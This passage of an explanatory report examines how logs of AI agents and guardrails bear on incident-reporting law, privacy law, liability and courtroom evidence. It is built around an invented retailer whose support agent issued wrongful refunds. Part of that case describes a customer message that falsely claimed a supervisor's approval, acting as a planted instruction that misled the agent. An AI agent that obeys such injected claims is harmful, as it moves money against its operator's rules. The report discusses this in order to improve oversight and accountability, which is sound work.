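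State officials also use powers that don't come from AI laws. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the July break-in, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena, according to TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

### Banks, cars and networks

Some older rules for other industries are more specific. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. Its detailed rules require firms to log several categories of events, including access control, changes to systems and network traffic. Firms must also protect their logs from tampering and deletion, detect when logging fails, and synchronize their clocks with a reliable source.

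Those requirements address many of the failures in earlier sections. A bank that followed them should notice if its guardrail stopped writing entries, and an investigator shouldn't have to work out a 33-second clock difference. But DORA doesn't specify which fields each entry must contain, and firms choose how long to keep their logs. A firm must notify its regulator of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

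Under the version of the US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles that took effect in June 2025, a manufacturer or operator must report a serious crash if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It doesn't have to decide whether the system caused the crash. Reports are due within five days for crashes that involve, for example, a death or a trip to hospital, and monthly for less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles. A similar rule for AI agents might require a report whenever an agent had used a payment tool shortly before a large loss. Companies would report many losses that the agent hadn't caused, but they couldn't avoid reporting by calling the cause uncertain.

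China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, a term that includes most companies running an online service, to keep relevant network logs for at least six months. The AI Act sets the same minimum, but the Chinese requirement applies regardless of whether AI is involved or how risky its use is. These logs may show only that the agent's server contacted the payment service at 02:15, without the amount or the guardrail's decision.

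Guardrail suppliers may have their own reporting duties. Since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers of products with digital elements must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. If attackers broke a guardrail sold as software, its maker might have to report this even if the company using the guardrail did not have to.

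| Regime | Who must act | Log contents and storage | Latest first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | providers and deployers | events relevant to three purposes; at least six months | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | providers of the most capable models | no set log; five years for incident documents under the code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code |
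| California SB 53 | developers of frontier models | none prescribed | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | large developers of frontier models | none prescribed | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| DORA | EU financial firms | categories of events; protection and clock rules; no fixed period | 4 hours after classification, at most 24 after awareness |
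| US crash-reporting order | makers and operators of automated vehicles | none prescribed | 5 days for serious crashes |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | network operators | relevant network logs; at least six months | separate rules |

### Standards for AI logs

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and listed in the Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The regulator can still challenge this presumption.

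The two standards projects that matter most for logs are the international draft ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft prEN 18229-1. ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities and an information model for recording events in AI systems. National standards bodies received it for comment and voting in 2025, and the European standards bodies have been working on adopting it. They have also been working on prEN 18229-1, which is broader and covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The Omnibus cited the delay in standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules, so companies designing logs in 2026 have had no settled European text to follow.

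An international standard doesn't automatically give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 24970 could become a good engineering guide, but it won't give them that presumption until the EU adopts and lists it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for fuller records that cover reasoning traces, rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. But it sets research priorities, and no regulator can enforce it. Many deployers of closed models also couldn't follow it in full, because they never receive the reasoning traces.

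### Does keeping a log prove compliance?

A log can only partly prove compliance, even with a duty to keep logs. Suppose the invented retailer ran a high-risk agent for a full year after the rules took effect. An inspector who arrived on 1 December could check that the log went back at least to 1 June and contained the kinds of event needed to spot risks.

The inspector would find it harder to judge whether the log was complete enough. In the invented night's records, the guardrail log was missing about 6% of the agent's refunds. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) set no minimum coverage, so the inspector would have to decide whether the missing entries showed an isolated fault or a system that couldn't do what the law requires. A scattered loss of 6% might be tolerable for monitoring trends, but much less so if the missing entries were mostly large payments.

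A log is even weaker evidence of compliance with the other duties. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, and a list of approvers' names doesn't establish that they could. A company could also meet its logging duty by accurately recording unlawful decisions.

The log is better evidence of a breach than of compliance. One authentic entry for a €240 refund with an empty approver field would show a breach of the retailer's policy, but correct entries can't rule out unrecorded refunds. Regulators should therefore compare logs with outside records, which they often can't do at present. In an open letter described by Uuk, civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties for large AI models rest on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

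### Filling in a first incident report

The Commission's draft template for Article 73 has five sections. They include administrative information, data on the system and the incident itself, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. The table compares the main items a first report might need with what the invented guardrail log contains.

| Item | From the guardrail log | Where to find the rest |
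|---|---|---|
| Time of the incident | time of each recorded call | ledger, for calls missing from the log |
| Time the company became aware | usually no | complaints, staff messages, alerts |
| System involved | agent version 3.2, policy refunds-14 | provider's record of the model version |
| What the agent did | calls requested, decisions, tool's response | payment ledger |
| Harm and people affected | order numbers and amounts | customer and order databases |
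| Causal link | an indication at most | transcript, replay |
| Performance of the guardrail | the rule that produced each decision | policy text, classifier scores, reviewer's screen |
| Corrective action | a new policy version, if there is one | change records |
| Whether the incident is reportable | no | legal assessment |

The log is most useful in the first hours, when a company needs to describe what happened before it knows why. But in the refund case, a report based on the log alone would have listed only four of the six wrong refunds, because the other two had no entry. A careful first report would say that the company had identified at least four wrong refunds from the log and was still comparing the log with the payment ledger.

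The company should also separate facts from hypotheses when it reports causes. "The guardrail allowed the refund" is a fact if the log is authentic. "The customer's message misled the agent" is a hypothesis on the first day, and the provider can revise it in the complete report. According to act legal, the Commission states that reporting an incident under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier for a company to report an uncertain cause openly.

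A developer could complete an SB 53 report without consulting a log, and the four required items would fit in a paragraph. Those items wouldn't answer most of the questions that Arnold and Llerena want answered after a serious incident, such as how the company detected it, how long detection took, and whether similar incidents had happened before. A guardrail log could help answer the last question, because it may contain earlier denials and escalations that show the same behavior.

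### The six refunds

The invented retailer probably has nothing to report under any of these AI laws. The agent isn't high-risk, so Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73 wouldn't apply even after 2027. Six wrong refunds are also unlikely to count as serious harm to property, particularly if property means physical objects. The model's provider may be subject to Article 55, but nothing in this case resembles the incidents that article covers. The American state laws apply to companies that develop frontier models, so they don't cover the retailer.

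DORA may apply to the payment processor, but six mistaken refunds that its systems carried out correctly wouldn't be a major incident. Ordinary bookkeeping law requires the retailer to keep accounting records of the payments, but it doesn't require the retailer to record the guardrail's decisions or the name of the person who approved a refund. If the agent emailed one customer's details to another, data-protection law could require a separate notification.

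The retailer could therefore delete its guardrail log after two weeks without breaking any AI-specific rule. Deleting it after customers have complained would be unwise, because the log may be evidence in a later claim. Contracts may be stricter than the law. A payment processor or insurer can require the retailer to keep approval records and report errors within days.

### How much detail the law should prescribe

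The case for prescribing log contents is that nobody can recover a field the software never recorded. Companies decide what to log before an incident, when storage costs are certain and an investigation seems unlikely. A company that expects to be sued also has a reason to record less. Standard fields would let regulators compare incidents across companies. Without them, a provider could meet a duty to log "relevant" events with entries that omit payment amounts. The list for biometric systems in Article 12 shows that lawmakers can write such requirements.

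Critics of detailed rules can point to the variety of AI systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) emphasizes that general-purpose AI can cause many forms of harm in many settings, and that new capabilities may appear after release and lead to unexpected types of incident. A fixed list of required records written for payment systems would omit what matters in a hospital, and it could become outdated. If a 2023 rule had required companies to log each prompt and reply, it would have missed most of what an agent does through its tools.

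A fuller log also intrudes more on privacy, since it contains more about customers and staff. Smaller companies might spend money on fields that nobody reads. The EU has recently moved toward flexibility. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a single template for providers' plans for monitoring their systems after sale, and replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template.

A workable compromise could build on DORA, which prescribes how firms must protect and monitor their logs but lets them choose most of the fields. For agents, the law could also require a few specific fields for any call that moves money, changes records or sends information outside the company. These would be the full arguments, the decision, the policy version, any approver, the result and an identifier shared with the outside system. The requirement should cover denied calls as well as allowed ones.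 The retailer's invented log entry already contains all of these fields, and they need very little storage.

Standards and regulators could handle the rest, such as classifier scores and reasoning traces, whose value depends on the system and may change as models do. Arnold and Llerena favor giving agencies limited power to update reporting rules for similar reasons. But the EU also left the details of logging to standards, and delays in those standards helped postpone the logging duty itself by at least 16 months. A short set of core requirements written into the law would not have had to wait for the standards.

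## Keeping logs within privacy law

Any rule requiring companies to log full arguments, approvers and results would also make them store more personal data. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts that storage, and it applies to the invented retailer even though the AI Act's logging duties don't. The GDPR covers information about any identifiable person. A guardrail log with no names still falls under it, because the retailer can look up order 58213 and find the customer.

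### The most useful fields are the most sensitive

Suppose the customer's message about the €240 refund, which falsely claimed a supervisor's agreement, also mentioned a recent hospital stay. An investigator needs the message to work out what persuaded the agent, but the hospital stay is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most information. The order page the agent retrieved may include a home address, and the reasoning trace may add a guess, such as that the customer is short of money. Tool arguments sometimes include a password or access token, which anyone who reads the entry could use to issue refunds. The policy version and the decision reveal almost nothing about the customer, but they are also of little use for explaining why the agent acted.

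The same conflict limits public research on incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that current incident databases are voluntary and usually lack reasoning traces, which could help explain how a planted instruction succeeded.

### Lawful basis, minimisation and storage limits

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the company that decides why and how to use personal data. For the refund log, that is the retailer. The retailer needs one of six legal grounds to keep the log. If EU or national law requires the log, the ground is legal obligation. Otherwise, it is usually the retailer's legitimate interests, such as preventing and correcting wrong payments, which it must weigh against the interests of the people in the log. Consent would be a poor choice because a customer could withdraw it after a suspicious refund.

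Keeping health data needs a further justification, such as the data being necessary for a legal claim. The retailer could rely on this to keep the hospital message once it expected a dispute over the refund. It would find it much harder to justify permanently keeping every customer's remarks about illness in case one of them sued.

Data minimisation means that the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. The retailer has to apply this test to each field in the log. To check the €200 rule, it needs the amount, the policy version and the approver, but not the customer's address. To investigate why the agent acted, it may need the whole message, though it probably doesn't need to keep the message as long as the other fields. Investigators can also use the adequacy requirement to argue for fuller logs, since a log kept to check a rule is inadequate if it lacks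 the data needed to do so.

The GDPR sets no fixed storage period. A company may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires, and it must be able to defend the period it chose. In a 2021 recommendation on logging, France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, considered six months to a year appropriate for most logs of activity on a computer system, and accepted up to about three years where a company can show a particular need. This is guidance for France only, and the CNIL wrote it for records of who opened or changed which data. Transcripts of customers' messages are more intrusive, so a company would need a stronger reason to keep them for a year.

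The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless data-protection law provides otherwise. The natural reading is that this duty makes six months of storage necessary under the GDPR, and that only a more specific privacy rule could shorten it. If the GDPR's general duty to delete unneeded data allowed a provider to delete logs after a month, the minimum would have almost no effect. Because the Act doesn't list the fields to log for most systems, a company can't cite it as a reason to keep every message and trace. After six months, the company needs another legal ground to keep even the fields that the Act did cover.

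### Requests for access and erasure

The customer can ask the retailer for a copy of their personal data, and the retailer normally has a month to answer, or up to three months if the request is complex. The copy would include the customer's messages and any log entries about the customer. This helps a customer who wants to challenge a decision, but the retailer must be able to find one person's data across thousands of transcripts and remove other people's details before sending the copy.

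The customer may not be entitled to J. Moreau's name. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, a man who was both an employee and a customer asked who had looked at his account. The EU's Court of Justice held that he could learn when and why staff had consulted his data. He was entitled to the names of employees who acted on the bank's instructions only if he needed them to exercise his rights and the bank took the employees' own rights into account.

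Customers can also ask the retailer to erase their data. The retailer can refuse to the extent that EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or that it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. If the customer asks the week after the disputed refund, the retailer can keep the entry, the message and the approval, but the exception wouldn't cover the customer's unrelated chat about shoe sizes.

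Under a less familiar right, a customer can demand that the retailer keep data it is about to delete, if the customer needs that data for a claim. The retailer can then use it for almost nothing else. A customer who learns of a two-week deletion schedule in time can therefore stop the deletion of their own records without a court order.

### Staff in the log

The refund log also records how J. Moreau works, so a manager could rank night-shift staff using the same figures that help an investigator judge whether an approval was informed.

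Consent is rarely a sound basis here, because an employee can't freely refuse an employer. The retailer would again have to rely on legitimate interests, and it must tell staff in advance what the log records and why. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. The court asked whether the employer had warned him beforehand, how far the monitoring went, and whether a milder measure would have been enough. Member states can add their own rules. In Germany, for example, the employees' elected works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor staff behavior or performance, and an approval log with names and times probably counts as one.

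How a log is used matters more than which fields it contains. The CNIL warns companies against using security logs to count staff working hours, because the logs are kept for a different purpose. The retailer could store a staff number in each entry and keep the list of names with one person outside Moreau's department, who would open it only to check a specific refund. Refunds could still be traced to a named approver, as the €200 rule requires, but the shift manager couldn't browse the names.

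### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

In a New York copyright case, a court needs records that users want deleted. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and want users' conversations as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. These are chat logs rather than guardrail logs, but they contain the same kind of content as an agent's transcript.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve everything, and asked whether the company could separate or anonymize the chats that users had deleted. By May, OpenAI still had not committed to doing so. Wang then ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

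The order created a problem for European users because a US court order isn't a legal obligation under the GDPR. Only EU or member-state law can create one. OpenAI could have tried to rely on the exception for legal claims, but a claim between a newspaper and OpenAI is a weak reason to keep every European user's deleted chats. According to OpenAI's public account, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or zero-retention business data.

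*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), which both sides agreed to, ended OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The order gives no reason for this exception. OpenAI also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of 89 web domains, wherever the user was. Lightcap says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025, and that a small legal and security team can open it only to meet legal obligations.

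Preserving logs is separate from handing them over. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted a sample of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations. Wang rejected this, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein found she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. The safeguards were the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and a protective order, which restricts what the parties can do with the evidence. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* adds that technical controls were meant to prevent the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data.

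The first attempt to remove identifying details removed too much. In their July 2026 request for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) write that an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions in the version delivered on 15 December, over a thousand for each affected conversation. Wang called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived on 22 January. OpenAI could repair the error only because it still had the originals.

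ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and to work out with the publishers how to de-identify them. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these logs are valuable to the publishers because the conversations date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block copied text, so they show behavior that later logs can't.

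The two sides still disagree about what the 20 million conversations prove. The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample, plus another 731,402 because of a processing error. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). In October, OpenAI used the sample in its own defense. Its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, as PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports.

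The replacements make up about 1.7 million conversations, or 9% of the sample. If the conversations they replaced had contained copied text ten times as often as the rest, the count would have been roughly 43 instead of 24. That is a large relative error, but copying would still have been rare within the sample. Searching only for verbatim text could matter more, because it misses answers that closely paraphrase an article.

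On 6 November 2026, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). In mid-November, he had not yet ruled on the two sides' requests for judgment without a trial.

### What the model provider keeps

A provider's records may have been deleted by the time an investigator asks for them. Under the terms Lightcap set out in 2025, OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. It removes consumer chats within 30 days of their deletion, while ChatGPT Enterprise administrators set their own retention period. Some API features also store conversation content so that an application can resume a conversation, and the business customer controls how long that content is kept. Terms change and vary by provider,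 so an investigator should get the terms that applied at the time of the incident.

If the retailer's provider had the 30-day term, it would delete its copy of the 12 November run around 12 December. If a customer complained three weeks after the run, the retailer would have nine days to get that copy preserved. The retailer can ask the provider to keep it, but the provider may not have to agree without a contract clause or a court order.

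Under a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI never logs the prompts or answers, so a later order cannot preserve them. This protects customers against a leak at the provider, which for a hospital or law firm may well be worth the loss of evidence. But the loss can be serious. Dai and colleagues could check an agent's record against the provider's copies only because the provider had kept them. With zero retention, the retailer's transcript is the only copy, so an investigator who suspects the retailer of editing it has nothing to compare it with.

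The retailer can still keep a full transcript itself, because the agreement binds only the provider. But it can't keep anything the provider never sends, so if a closed model's reasoning trace stays on the provider's servers and the provider doesn't store it, no record of it remains.

### Technical compromises

Several techniques reduce the conflict, and they differ mainly in what an investigator can still do months later.

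| Method | What an investigator can still do | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction at capture | read the rest of the entry | the redacted text, including any redacted by mistake |
| Pseudonyms | link one person's calls across the log | the person's name, unless the list of names survives |
| Fingerprints of content | confirm a copy that somebody supplies | the content itself |
| Encryption with deletable keys | read everything until the key goes | every copy under that key, all at once |
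| Short full retention, extended after an alert | read flagged runs in full | runs that nobody flags in time |
| Access under supervision | read everything | speed, and some independence |

Redaction at capture is right for passwords and access tokens, because an investigator can identify the credential the agent used from a label such as "refund key 3". It is a poor method for messages, because the software removes text before anyone knows what might matter in a later dispute. OpenAI needed 38 days to correct its over-redacted sample. If the same tool had redacted the log at capture, the original text would not have been saved and the log would have stayed unusable.

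Pseudonyms preserve more, because if the log calls a customer "K-20417" everywhere, an investigator can still find two refunds on one order or five requests from one person. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers have recovered sensitive information from pseudonymized and aggregated data. An order number, an exact time and a city may together identify someone without a name. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a dispute over a failed bank, that pseudonymized data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. An outside investigator without the list of names might therefore have lighter duties than the retailer, for which the data remains personal.

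Deletable keys let a retailer make a customer's messages unreadable without breaking a tamper-evident log. If the retailer deletes a message itself from a hash chain, the entry's fingerprint no longer matches and the log looks altered. Instead, the software encrypts each customer's messages with a separate key and calculates the chain over the encrypted text. Destroying the key makes the messages unreadable in the log and in every backup, while the chain stays valid. The CNIL, writing about blockchains in 2018, accepted that making data practically inaccessible in this way comes close to erasure, but did not treat the two as the same. Deleting a 32-byte key takes an instant, so a legal hold must cover the keys as well as the log, and the retailer should record who destroyed each key and when. A transcript that mentions two customers needs separate encryption for each one's data, or one person's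 erasure request will destroy the other's evidence.

For most companies, the most practical arrangement is to keep full transcripts for a short time. The retailer might keep them for 30 days, or longer for any run connected with an alert, and keep the core fields of each log entry for a year. Alerts should include complaints, reversed payments and mismatches with the payment ledger as well as denials. If only denials counted, the retailer would keep the transcripts for the 60 denied calls from the invented night but lose those for all six wrong refunds, since four had "allow" entries and two had no entries.

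A company could keep a random 2% of all other runs as well, with identifying details removed where possible. This would be useful for measuring error rates but not for settling disputes. The chance that such a sample would include even one of the six wrong refunds is

$$1-0.98^6\approx 11\%$$

if each came from a separate run.

Supervised access keeps the record complete but restricts who can read it. The publishers first inspected OpenAI's training data this way, on OpenAI's laptops in a room in San Francisco. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later said OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results. OpenAI replied that the publishers had asked for the change that wiped a temporary drive, and that no actual data was lost. Whichever account is right, OpenAI both owned the evidence and ran the machines used to inspect it. Having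 a neutral host run the machines, chosen by both sides or by a court, would remove that source of dispute and still keep customers' messages within a controlled system.

### A fingerprint of the refund message

Storing only fingerprints seems to offer the best of both, since a log without messages can't leak them. Suppose the retailer's log holds no text from the customer who asked for the €240 refund, only the SHA-256 fingerprint $h=H(m)$ of the message $m$. The customer later denies having mentioned a supervisor and supplies a copy $m'$ of what they say they wrote. The investigator calculates its fingerprint and checks whether

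$$H(m')=h$$

If the two hashes match, the customer's copy is the text that the guardrail recorded, though the match doesn't show who typed it. If they differ, the customer may have changed the text, but an email program could also have caused the mismatch by altering a single line break. If the customer supplies no copy, the investigator has only a 32-byte hash, from which nobody can reconstruct the message.

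That protection fails when the content is easy to guess. Suppose the retailer asks customers for a four-digit code to confirm a refund, and the log stores the code's fingerprint in a separate field. Anyone with the log can calculate the fingerprints of all 10,000 possible codes and see which one matches. A computer that tests ten million codes a second can do this in a thousandth of a second.

Combining fields in one fingerprint adds only limited protection. There are 90,000 possible five-digit order numbers and 100,000 possible amounts up to €1,000, so a fingerprint of both has nine billion possible inputs, which the same computer could try in 15 minutes. A fingerprint of a long message in the customer's own words is far harder to reverse, but if the message is a standard form in which only the code varies, its fingerprint is no safer than one of the code alone.

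The retailer can prevent this by hashing each message together with a long random number $r$, so that the fingerprint becomes $H(r,m)$. Each entry gets its own $r$, stored away from the log. An attacker who doesn't have $r$ can't check a guess at the code without guessing $r$ too, but the investigator can still use $r$ to test the customer's copy. When the storage period ends, the retailer destroys $r$, and nobody can then use the fingerprint to confirm or recover the message. The retailer should settle any open complaint about the refund before destroying $r$.

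## Deciding who is responsible and liable

The €240 refund in the hypothetical case came from the retailer's account, so the payment is in the retailer's name. To find out who initiated it, an investigator has to trace it back through every person and program that passed it on. A court then has to decide who bears the loss, which may be someone who never handled the refund.

### Tracing the request to its source

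Nian and colleagues describe a typical chain that runs from a user to an agent, a skill (an add-on that gives the agent a new ability), a tool and an outside service. Each party usually sees only part of the chain. Chan and colleagues point out that the company behind a tool learns only what concerns its own service. For example, the retailer's payment processor receives an order number and an amount, but not the customer's message.

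The record of a chain of actions often has a gap where one agent hands work to another. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A gives a task to agent B, which runs another company's skill, and the skill calls a service that returns sensitive data. The log records only agent B and its call. It doesn't show that A started the task or that B chose the skill while running, so a reader would probably blame B's operator. Suppose each of the four hand-offs between the five parties in a chain leaves a usable record 95% of the time, independently of the others. Only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of actions would then have a usable record of every hand-off, and about 28 of the night's 150 allowed refunds would have a gap.

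Shared credentials make it even harder to tell who issued a payment. If the support agent, a second agent that handles returns and three employees all use "refund key 3", the processor's ledger shows the same key for every payment. The investigator could compare payment times with staff shifts, and network addresses with the agent's server, but these checks would not distinguish the agent from an employee working through that server. Giving each agent its own key after an incident helps only with later ones.

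### Agent identifiers and signed delegation

An agent identifier is a label that an agent presents to the services it uses so they can record which agent made a request. Amazon complained about the lack of one when it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. According to Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*, Amazon argued that it couldn't tell the assistant from a human because the assistant didn't identify itself.

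Anyone can copy a bare label. A signed delegation is harder to fake. The retailer's authorization server might sign a statement that the support agent may refund up to €200 on order 58213 until 03:00, and the payment service would check the signature and the limits before paying. If the agent passes the job on, each later agent should receive no more authority than the one before it:

$$A_n\subseteq A_{n-1}\subseteq\dots\subseteq A_0$$

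Here $A_0$ is the authority the retailer granted and $A_n$ is the authority the last agent holds. Checking this one link at a time isn't enough, because an agent with a €200 limit could give two sub-agents €150 each. Both would pass the check, but together they could refund €300. Somebody has to keep a running total of refunds for the whole task.

Linking the records of a task requires a label that they all share. A design described in Fortune (2026) uses a short-lived task reference, which links the records but grants no authority. The agent's provider ties this reference to the rule the user approved in a signed authorization record, and a shop checks a proposed purchase against that rule. If the user has forbidden purchases, the sale stops even when the agent's account access would allow it.

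Even a perfect delegation record shows only whether the agent had permission, not whether the user understood that permission or the agent used it sensibly. As with signed log entries, anyone who holds the signing key can sign a false record.

### The account holder, the cause and the defendant

The account holder, the party that caused the harm and the party that is legally liable can all be different. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, had to distinguish between two of these parties in Amazon's case against Perplexity. In March, a lower court had barred Perplexity from letting its AI assistant access users' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) read that ruling as suggesting that breaking a website's terms could support a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law.

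The appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals ruling on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents. The decision covers only the claims under federal and California anti-hacking law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that it leaves open claims for breach of contract and other civil wrongs, and that the question of access depends on the facts of each case.

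The dispute was about who had acted, not what any particular log entry proved. But HaystackID, an electronic evidence company, points out that records of such a purchase can be split between the user's device, the user's account and systems the AI provider controls. A claim over an unwanted purchase might need records from all three.

A company generally can't escape responsibility by treating its agent as a separate person. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages to a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so the case didn't depend on the airline's records.

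In the refund case, the account belonged to the retailer. The customer's false claim, the agent's readiness to accept it, the missing instruction to check returns and J. Moreau's approval may all have contributed to the loss. If the agent had promised the customer a refund, the retailer would be the obvious party to sue to enforce that promise, whichever of these factors led to it.

### Getting a log admitted in a US court

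In a US federal court, the party offering a log must first authenticate it, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the log is what the party says it is. This is a low standard. An engineer can testify about how the guardrail writes entries, or show under Rule 901(b)(9) that the process produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify machine-generated records in writing, so no witness has to attend just to authenticate them. Rule 902(14) does the same for copied data, which experts usually verify by comparing hash values.

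The hearsay rule, a separate obstacle, restricts the use of people's out-of-court statements to prove that what they said is true. A guardrail's automatic "allow" generally isn't hearsay because a guardrail isn't a person, but statements by people that the log records can be. Courts can admit those statements under the business-records exception if someone with knowledge supplied the information at about the time of the event, the company kept the record as part of its regular business, and nothing suggests that the record is untrustworthy.

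| Part of the record | Offered to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow" at 02:14 | what the guardrail decided | authentication |
| Moreau's recorded approval | that Moreau approved | possible hearsay; business-records exception |
| Customer's message | what the agent read | authentication only, because nobody is relying on its truth |
| Classifier's score | that the message was fraudulent | reliability |
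| Company's report a week later | why the refund happened | hearsay, and perhaps written for litigation |

The last row reflects a 1943 Supreme Court case, *Palmer v. Hoffman*, in which a railway couldn't use its own report of a collision as a business record. The court reasoned that the report's main use was in litigation, not in running trains. A log that a guardrail writes every night is much more likely to qualify as a business record than an account that managers write after a complaint.

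Authentication doesn't establish that the software was right. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) is concerned that a party could introduce an AI system's conclusion through a certificate, or through a witness who merely "pressed the button". Its proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. A court would also consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output.

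Rule 707 isn't in force. After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest date it could take effect more than three years away.

The rule would matter more when a party offers a fraud score of 0.83 as proof of fraud than when a party offers "allow" to show that the guardrail let the call through, because only the first use relies on the guardrail's assessment being correct. An AI reader's summary of a thousand transcripts would raise the same concern, because the jury would have to trust a reading that nobody can cross-examine.

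### The English presumption and the Post Office

By contrast, English criminal courts apply a common-law presumption that a computer was working properly until someone offers evidence that it wasn't, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The Expert Witness Institute says the burden then shifts to the party relying on the computer evidence. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly.

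The Post Office cases showed how hard it can be to raise that doubt. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, reported shortfalls that branch managers couldn't explain. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 of them were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Convictions rose from about eight a year to more than 50, and that rise alone should have prompted questions about the software.

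In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the software, could alter branch accounts remotely. The defendants had needed this information at their trials, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024.

The ministry asked for views on reform in January 2025, and the call closed that April. The call did not change the law, so a lawyer should check for later legislation before relying on the presumption. BCS, the professional body for computing, called the presumption "increasingly unfit", Computer Weekly reported. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer and longtime campaigner for reform, wants a regularly updated code of practice for judges and lawyers. The ministry, however, was concerned that making prosecutors prove every device reliable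 would slow cases down, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*.

The ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, but not data that a device merely records. A guardrail log contains both. The stored text of a customer's message is recorded, the classifier's score for it is generated, and the time of the entry is arguably either. A duty to disclose would avoid some of these arguments. It could require anyone relying on a log to hand over the log's list of known faults, its change history and any record of who can edit it. The Post Office defendants lacked this kind of disclosure, which would be much cheaper than proving the whole system reliable.

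### What a log can show about fault

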